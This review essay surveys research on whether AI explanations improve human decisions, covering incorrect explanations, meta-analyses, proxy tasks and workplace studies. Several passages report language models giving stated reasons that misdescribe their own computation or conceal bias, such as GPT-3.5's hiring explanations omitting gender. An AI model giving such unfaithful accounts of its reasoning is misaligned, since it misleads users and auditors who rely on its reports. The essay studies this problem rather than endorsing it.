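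Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied what people learn from incorrect explanations of correct advice. They had 160 people classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, first alone, then with or without an AI's help, then alone again. The AI's advice was always correct. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the incorrect ones used features of the wrong styles. The first row of the table is calculated from the published final scores and improvements.

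| Measure | No AI | Advice only | Correct explanations | Incorrect explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, before | 54.2% | 51.6% | 58.8% | 52.1% |
| Accuracy during the main task | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy alone, afterwards | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Score for describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that people learned flawed reasoning from the incorrect explanations and later did worse on their own. The evidence that they learned flawed reasoning is moderate, because people shown incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than those shown only the advice, but not significantly worse than those shown correct explanations.

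The evidence that people shown incorrect explanations did worse on the final test than those shown correct ones is weak. The nine-point gap between the groups was not significant (p = .085), and about seven points of it existed before anyone received help. People shown incorrect explanations still improved by 11 points. The difference was clearer while the AI was helping, when they were less accurate than people shown correct explanations. Since the AI's advice was always right, every mistake they made at that stage was under-reliance.

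Expertise may offer some protection against incorrect explanations. Baer and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which 136 people identified birds with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made participants less accurate, especially non-experts. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) also reports a study with 136 participants, and adds that people's cognitive styles affected how they made decisions with different forms of explanation.

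Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) found in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* that wrong explanations can be worse than none. They recruited 160 people to answer yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. An AI answered 16 of the 20 questions correctly. Its explanations marked the relevant parts of the video and listed the actions and objects it had detected. One group saw these explanations, and another saw explanations the system had generated for different questions.

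People who saw the real explanations made fewer errors than people who saw only the AI's answers, and people who saw the mismatched explanations made more. The mismatched explanations also made people agree with the AI less, although its answers were the same. Nourani and colleagues suggest that these participants lost trust in the system.

People may also have looked in the wrong place. Someone who jumps to a marked part of the video and finds no orange has good reason to answer "no". The real explanations did not detectably improve how well people predicted the AI's answers to new questions, so they may have helped by making answers easier to check, without teaching people much about the system's logic.

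In these last experiments, the wrong explanations misdescribed the building, the bird or the video. An explanation can also be unfaithful to the system's reasoning even when every fact it cites is true. For example, an aid might recommend a scan because of a patient's age but tell the doctor that the reason is her cough. She may really have a cough, so examining her will not reveal the aid's actual reason.

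### Why a language model's reasons may not match its computation

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It has learned from many explanations that people wrote, so its reasons can be plausible even if they don't describe the computation behind its answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and the model combines the results to get 95. But when researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human writing but had to develop its own way of doing it.

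*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, also reports an unfamiliar method in three other models. These models represent numbers as points on a helix, and the paper proposes that they add by manipulating the helix.

A wrong explanation of a hiring decision can hide discrimination. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality, but never gender.

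A manager who read any one of these explanations would have found nothing wrong with it, because the bias became visible only when the researchers changed the gender and asked again. Matton and colleagues applied the same idea to 30 medical exam questions, removing one piece of information at a time. They measured the correlation between how much each piece affected a model's answers and how often the model mentioned it. The correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 1 would be a perfect match. These estimates are imprecise, and all three models are now old.

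### A test of 18 newer models

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models' explanations help an observer predict how those models will answer similar questions. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. The researchers then pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Five other language models predict how the first model will judge the new patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.

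The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, meaning that the explanation removed 30% of their errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, for gains of 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them.

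In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

Some of the gain might come from any sensible explanation, whether or not it describes the model's own reasoning. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. The substitutes worked nearly as well, producing between 88% and 95% of the gain across the five families tested. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

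The remaining difference was statistically clear in every family, which is evidence that models have some information about their own decisions. But the difference is small, so most of what the predictors learned was also available to a model given only the question and the answer. The explanations may still be faithful, because different models may weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways.

An explanation can also pass this test without describing the actual computation. Someone who believed that Claude adds by carrying the one would correctly predict every sum it gets right. That may be enough for a user who only wants to know how an aid will treat similar cases, but not for one who needs to know when the method will fail. The predictors were also language models, so the results do not show how much people would learn from the same explanations.

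Larger models may not solve the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained an answer by editing the input in a way that should change the answer. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point rise in how often the edit did so. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in the open model families Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, but no clear trend among proprietary models.

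Some stated reasons are wrong about the text the model was given. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models answer a question by choosing among several candidates, then identify which one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific claims, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. When the claim was accurate, adding the missing fact changed the model's choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did in one set of tests, but not reliably in the other two.

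### Using only models that people can read

One way to avoid unfaithful explanations is to use only models simple enough to show in full. Users then see the computation itself, so they do not need an approximation or a justification of it.

The main objection to readable models is that they may give worse advice. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that many of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by 2021 were black boxes, perhaps because black boxes seem to perform better on data with very many variables, such as medical images and genetic data. A short formula can combine a patient's age and temperature, but a scan contains a vast number of pixels that mean little individually. Banning unreadable models would also rule out language models.

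A less accurate model could still lead to better decisions if people used it better. Suppose a black box is right 90% of the time and a user follows 90% of its advice, whether right or wrong. In a choice between two options, she is right 82% of the time. A readable model that is right only 85% of the time would raise this to 87% if seeing its logic led her to follow 95% of its right advice and only 60% of its wrong advice. If she followed its advice as she did the black box's, her accuracy would fall to 78%. The case for readable models therefore depends on people noticing the models' errors, and in the apartment experiments, people corrected a readable model's worst errors no more than a black box's.

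### Keeping explanations for audits

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors make decisions about individual patients. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary of a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, she would use explanations to audit and monitor medical systems instead. She thinks doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population.

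Telling doctors to be sceptical may not be enough. In research that Ghassemi presented in the talk, experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but the advice influenced them just as much.

An explanation that is only roughly faithful can still be useful in an audit, because auditors need it only to decide what to test. Suppose heatmaps suggest that a model relied on a hospital's printed label in 300 out of 1,000 chest scans. A doctor looking at one of these scans cannot tell whether the diagnosis or the heatmap is wrong. But auditors can cover the labels, run the model again and count how many diagnoses change.

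Auditors who only read explanations could be misled as easily as anyone else. If they had searched GPT-3.5's hiring explanations for mentions of gender, they would have found none and might have approved the model. An audit can also go out of date. Ghassemi warns that a model may start giving wrong predictions when a new disease appears, so somebody has to keep comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes.

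Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend a wider role for explanations. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, they revisit the criticisms of explanation methods and maintain that medicine needs them. Audits can miss errors that arise in a single case. A dosing aid could pass every audit and still recommend a dangerous dose after a nurse mistypes a patient's weight. But even an aid with an opaque computation can display its inputs accurately, so the doctor could still catch this mistake.

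## What the experiments show together and whether they were fair tests

Each of the competing views has some experiments that support it, so selected results could be used to defend any of them. Pooling the results is a better way to learn how often explanations help, but the answer depends on what researchers compare explained advice with and on whether their experiments gave people a fair chance to benefit from the explanations.

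### Three baselines and three verdicts

Researchers can compare people who get explained advice with three different baselines:

- Comparing them with people who get no advice measures the value of the aid and its explanation together.
- Comparing them with people who get the same advice unexplained isolates the value of the explanation.
- Comparing them with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever does better, tests for human-AI synergy.

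One experiment allows all three comparisons. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed 102 people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. Some participants had no help, some saw a simulated AI's answer, and some saw its answer with an explanation. The AI was correct about 75% of the time, and people who saw explanations were correct 74% of the time.

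| Baseline | Accuracy of the baseline | Difference with explained advice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 46% | +28 points | The aid helps a great deal |
| Same advice, unexplained | 68% | +6 points | The explanation helps a little |
| Better of person and AI alone | 75% | −1 point | There is no synergy |

All three verdicts are correct, but each is about a different question. A company selling the aid could truthfully advertise the 28-point gain, although people got 22 of those points from the advice alone. Only the last row would help the company decide whether to replace its users with the AI.

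### What the pooled results show

To combine results from experiments on different tasks, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. In the meal experiment, the standard deviation was about 12 percentage points, so the six-point benefit of explanations was about 0.5 standard deviations.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined results from nine articles. People given advice with explanations did better than people given no advice by 0.59 standard deviations (95% interval 0.39 to 0.79), but better than people given advice without explanations by only 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30). The second interval includes both a modest harm and a useful benefit from adding explanations.

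That second estimate came from just 11 comparisons. Two tested only a statement of how confident the AI was, which Schemmer and colleagues counted as an explanation. The meal experiment was among the more favourable, but its six-point benefit is uncertain. Buçinca and colleagues found it statistically significant in an analysis that appears to have treated each of about 2,000 answers as a separate observation, although one person's answers tend to resemble each other. When Schemmer and colleagues compared people instead of answers, the interval just included zero. Only 19 people had seen the advice without an explanation.

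Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated this analysis with 27 articles and found similar results. People did better with explained advice than with no advice by 0.52 standard deviations, and better than with unexplained advice by 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If scores were as spread out as in the meal experiment, 0.09 standard deviations would be about one percentage point.

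Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from unclear assignment to groups or the exclusion of participants afterwards. Explanations improved performance by 0.28 standard deviations in the studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall benefit was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant.

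Most of the experiments in Haag's data seem to have found a small effect or none, rather than a mix of large benefits and large harms that average out to near zero. Removing five unusual comparisons out of 68 eliminated most of the variation beyond what chance would produce and left the average at 0.10.

Explanations may still change behaviour. Haag pooled overall accuracy, in which gains from following right advice more often can cancel losses from following wrong advice more often. The analysis therefore cannot distinguish explanations that persuade people from ones that people ignore.

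Haag also compared types of explanation and found an average effect of 0.11 for those that identified the most important features, 0.07 for those that showed similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. These differences could easily have arisen by chance. Explanations of the same type can differ greatly in how easy they are to check, so the results are not evidence against the view that explanations help when they make checking easier.

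The largest of these meta-analyses, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), tested for synergy using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

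Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in synergy depending on whether the AI explained its advice or stated its confidence, and they suggest that researchers may therefore want to put less emphasis on explanations. But their analysis is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because much of their comparison is between experiments that also differed in task, participants and AI. Haag compared people who did and did not see explanations in the same experiment.

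They did find a large difference depending on who was better at the task. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. They illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, which used the same interface and equally accurate AIs:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
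|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. This is plausible, since someone who knows birds can often see that the AI has named the wrong one. But researchers did not randomly assign participants' relative skill, and tasks that people do well may differ in other ways, such as how easy the answer is to check.

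### Whether people had a chance to learn

People who never find out whether an aid was right have little chance to learn when to trust it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger and colleagues argue that this made the pooled results too pessimistic. For the August 2026 version, they re-analysed the data collected by Vaccaro and colleagues, noting which experiments gave outcome feedback (telling participants the right answer after they had decided).

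The typical study had a single session with about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any groups with feedback. Lai and colleagues, cited by Berger and colleagues, likewise found feedback in only 6 of the 124 studies of human-AI decision-making they surveyed.

When people saw explanations but got no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30, although the interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference when the advice came without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve synergy mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

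This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is only suggestive. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so those that gave feedback may have found more synergy for other reasons. The result for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 effect sizes, apparently from four papers.

One of the four is the paper by Bansal and colleagues, whose participants were about as accurate as the AI, which makes synergy easier to achieve with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with other study features included alongside feedback, and the direction of the result did not change. But an analysis with so few papers cannot reliably separate the effect of feedback from the effects of everything else those papers had in common.

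The experiments also provide little evidence that the explanations helped. Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing explanations over showing the AI's confidence. In another of the four papers, Alufaisan and colleagues found that the AI's advice helped people but that explaining it did not help them further. If feedback had made explanations valuable, people who saw them in these experiments should have done better than those who did not.

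The later experiment by Marusich and colleagues was similarly discouraging. Explanations did not make people more accurate, even when they received feedback after every decision. But 20 decisions may be too few to learn from.

Berger and colleagues point out that most studies report only an average over all cases, which would hide any improvement in later cases. They examined three datasets that recorded each decision in order. Over time, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely, but only when they had informative signals. So people can learn from experience with an aid, though this doesn't show that explanations help them learn.

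Even if feedback makes explanations work, many users will not get any. A doctor who rejects an aid's advice to order a scan may never find out what the scan would have shown. An investor may wait decades to learn whether a recommended pension was a good choice, and by then the aid will have changed.

### Questions that an ideal reasoner could not answer

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if they gave people enough information to work out the best decision. At a minimum, participants need to know what they can choose, what might turn out to be true, how the researchers will score each choice, and how the evidence they see relates to the truth.

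For example, in one imagined experiment, people decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. Participants learn that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. They lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is late or turn down one that is on time.

Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it warns that a flight will be late. If half of all flights are late, this warning has an 80% chance of being right, so a participant should not book. But if only 10 in every 100 flights are late, the AI will correctly flag 8 of those 10 and wrongly flag 18 of the 90 punctual ones. Only 8 of its 26 warnings, or 31%, will be right, so the participant should book the flight.

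The instructions are the same in both cases, so even a perfect reasoner could not use them to tell what to do. In Hullman and colleagues' example, participants also see how confident the AI is. This would help only if the figure were the chance that the particular prediction was right, which the instructions leave unclear. If the researchers then accuse participants of over-reliance for following wrong warnings, they are judging participants by information that they withheld from them.

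Scoring decisions by how they turned out can also be unfair. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has made a sensible choice even if the day stays dry. Hullman and colleagues would compare her choice with the best one she could have made from the forecast. If an ideal reasoner could get only 80% of the answers right with the same information, a participant who gets 75% has done well.

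One review covered 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, participants made decisions that could be scored, and the researchers in all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 studies gave participants in at least one group enough information to decide well. Another 25 did not, and the remaining four were unclear. At least 14 of the 39 paid everyone a flat fee, so participants had to guess how much accuracy mattered.

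Researchers may object that participants bring their own knowledge to an experiment, since most people know something about flight delays. Hullman and colleagues reply that an experiment that relies on this knowledge also tests whether participants' beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. Someone who mostly flies from an airport with few delays could reason perfectly and still score poorly.

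This criticism means that researchers often cannot conclude that people were irrational to follow the wrong advice. But Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that one group did better than another, even if nobody had enough information to do well. The small average difference between explained and unexplained advice therefore still stands as an estimate of what happened in these experiments.

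The criticism is also weak where participants can work out the answer from what is on the screen. In the maze experiments, a route that crossed a wall was invalid however accurate the AI was on average, so anyone who looked closely enough could reject it.

### Predicting the AI and deciding well

Many researchers give people a proxy task, such as predicting the AI's answer, or ask which explanation they prefer, instead of testing their decisions. A companion study to the meal experiment tested whether either method is a good substitute.

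In the companion study, 183 people saw the same photographs and the true fat content of each meal, and predicted the AI's decision. Participants in both studies saw two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
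| Preferred by, after predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by, after making their own decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy of own decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of own decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer relying on the proxy task would conclude that the explanations worked equally well and that people preferred the similar meals. But people who had to make their own decisions preferred the ingredient list, even though it left them significantly less able to correct the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both studies and got the same main results.

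They suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI, but can ignore it when making their own decisions. Some evidence comes from 11 people who thought aloud while making the decisions, which probably made them pay more attention. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task.

The studies found a conflict between preference and performance, but it was limited. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations, because the AI was usually right and people did about equally well with either explanation when it was. Preferring the ingredient list would matter most where the AI's errors are common or serious. The studies also covered only one subject and two kinds of explanation, so they show that proxy tasks and preferences can be misleading but don't establish how often this happens.

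The same caution applies to evidence from other proxy tasks, such as predicting how an AI will classify wavy lines or how a language model will answer a similar question. An explanation that improves these predictions has taught people something about the AI, but the improvement doesn't show whether they would use that knowledge in their own decisions.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Berger and colleagues classified all 370 effect sizes as coming from laboratory or online experiments. People at work may know more about the task, care more about the result and have less time to read explanations, so an aid could help them more or less than it helps participants in an experiment.

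Users outside an experiment often have to ask for an explanation. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes a laboratory study in which 363 business students set the price of an imaginary holiday rental. A human or AI adviser then recommended a different price and offered to explain. Only about half asked for the explanation, and they were less likely to ask the AI than the human. Many who asked still kept their original price, although every recommendation would have increased their expected revenue. Most experiments put the explanation on the screen, so they may overestimate the effect of explanations that users have to request.

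*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company. According to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the company was Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its employees decided how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of the decisions, they got recommendations from a simple model that took a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine learning model that they could not readily understand.

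Employees accepted more recommendations from the model they could not understand than from the simple one. They often made up stories about why the simple model recommended a particular number, and then overruled it. Where the two models performed about equally well, this led to more empty shelves and lower sales. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because employees thought they understood the situation better than they did.

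This is valuable evidence because the employees were doing their own jobs and the company could measure the results in sales. It also shows a different drawback of transparency from the one in the apartment experiments, where people overruled the clear model too little when it made its worst mistakes. But the two models differed in more than transparency. The machine learning model used 16 weeks of sales and data on promotions and holidays, and employees knew that their colleagues had helped develop and test it. Brown reports that the researchers attribute its greater acceptance to this involvement and to the difficulty of questioning the model. A fairer test would compare the same model with and without an explanation.

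Medicine has much more evidence from real workplaces, though little of it isolates the effect of explanations. In *Effect of clinical decision-support systems*, Bright, Wong and Dhurjati (2012) reviewed 148 trials (BMJ Best Practice, 2016) and found that clinical aids generally improved the process of care, for instance by getting doctors to give recommended treatments more often. But the review did not find enough evidence to conclude that patients' health improved.

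How often doctors give the recommended treatment is a measure of their agreement with the recommendation. Many medical recommendations have good evidence behind them, but an aid that persuaded doctors to follow a poor guideline could also score well on this measure. To tell the difference, researchers would have to track what happens to the patients, which takes longer and requires far more patients.

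The review covered trials published up to January 2011, well before language models, but researchers still describe a similar gap. According to *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (February 2026), there are many controlled experiments on AI assistance for doctors but few studies in clinical settings.

### When the aid is usually better than its user

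Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments published by June 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, published in June 2026, notes that advanced language models now match or exceed trained physicians on certification exams for kidney specialists, but that there is limited and mixed evidence that they make clinicians' diagnoses more accurate in realistic settings.

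Some trials have found clear benefits from AI in general. *Telemedicine and artificial intelligence in family medicine practice* combines three randomised trials, on detecting skin cancer, assessing chest pain and screening for an irregular heartbeat. Together they imply that AI roughly doubled the odds of a correct decision, which would raise accuracy from 60% to about 76%. Three trials of such different tasks are a weak basis for an average. They also compared AI with no AI, so they don't show whether explanations improve decisions.

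A strong model does not guarantee that people will decide well with it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that a medical model's accuracy does not establish that clinicians who use it reason more accurately. Improving on an aid also becomes harder as the aid gets better. In a choice between two options, a user does better than the aid only if she overrides it correctly more often than wrongly. If the aid is right with probability p, she therefore has to be more than p/(1 − p) times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice.

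| Aid is right (p) | How many times as likely she must be to override wrong advice | Most she could add to the aid's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 40 points |
| 75% | 3 | 25 points |
| 90% | 9 | 10 points |
| 95% | 19 | 5 points |
| 99% | 99 | 1 point |

Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time, and a user overrides 40% of its wrong advice and 4% of its right advice. She is ten times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice, so she tells them apart well. Yet she would be right only 93.2% of the time, less often than the aid alone. If the aid were right 75% of the time, the same override rates would bring her to 82%, which is better than the aid alone.

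Suppose a persuasive explanation halves both rates, so that she overrides 20% of the wrong advice and 2% of the right advice. Her accuracy rises to 94.1%, even though she catches half as many errors. As aids improve, experiments that compare explained with unexplained advice could therefore find more benefit from explanations that only make people agree with the aid more often.

Whether that is a real benefit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In this example, the explanation increases the share of cases with an uncaught error from 3% to 4% and reduces the share with a needless override from 3.8% to 1.9%. If an uncaught error does more than about twice as much harm as a needless override, the user is better off without the explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where it may be worth keeping a person involved to prevent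 rare but very harmful errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

More accurate aids also give people fewer errors to learn from. In an experiment with 30 cases, an aid that is right 75% of the time makes 7 or 8 errors on average. One that is right 95% of the time makes 1 or 2, and about a fifth of participants would see none at all (0.95³⁰ = 0.21). Feedback on the 95% aid would teach participants that it is usually right, which is useful, but very little about when it is wrong.

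Researchers can add errors so that they have enough to study. But if they also tell participants how accurate the aid normally is, the instructions will not match what participants experience. Hullman and colleagues found this mismatch in several studies and warn that it makes it hard to say whether participants decided badly.
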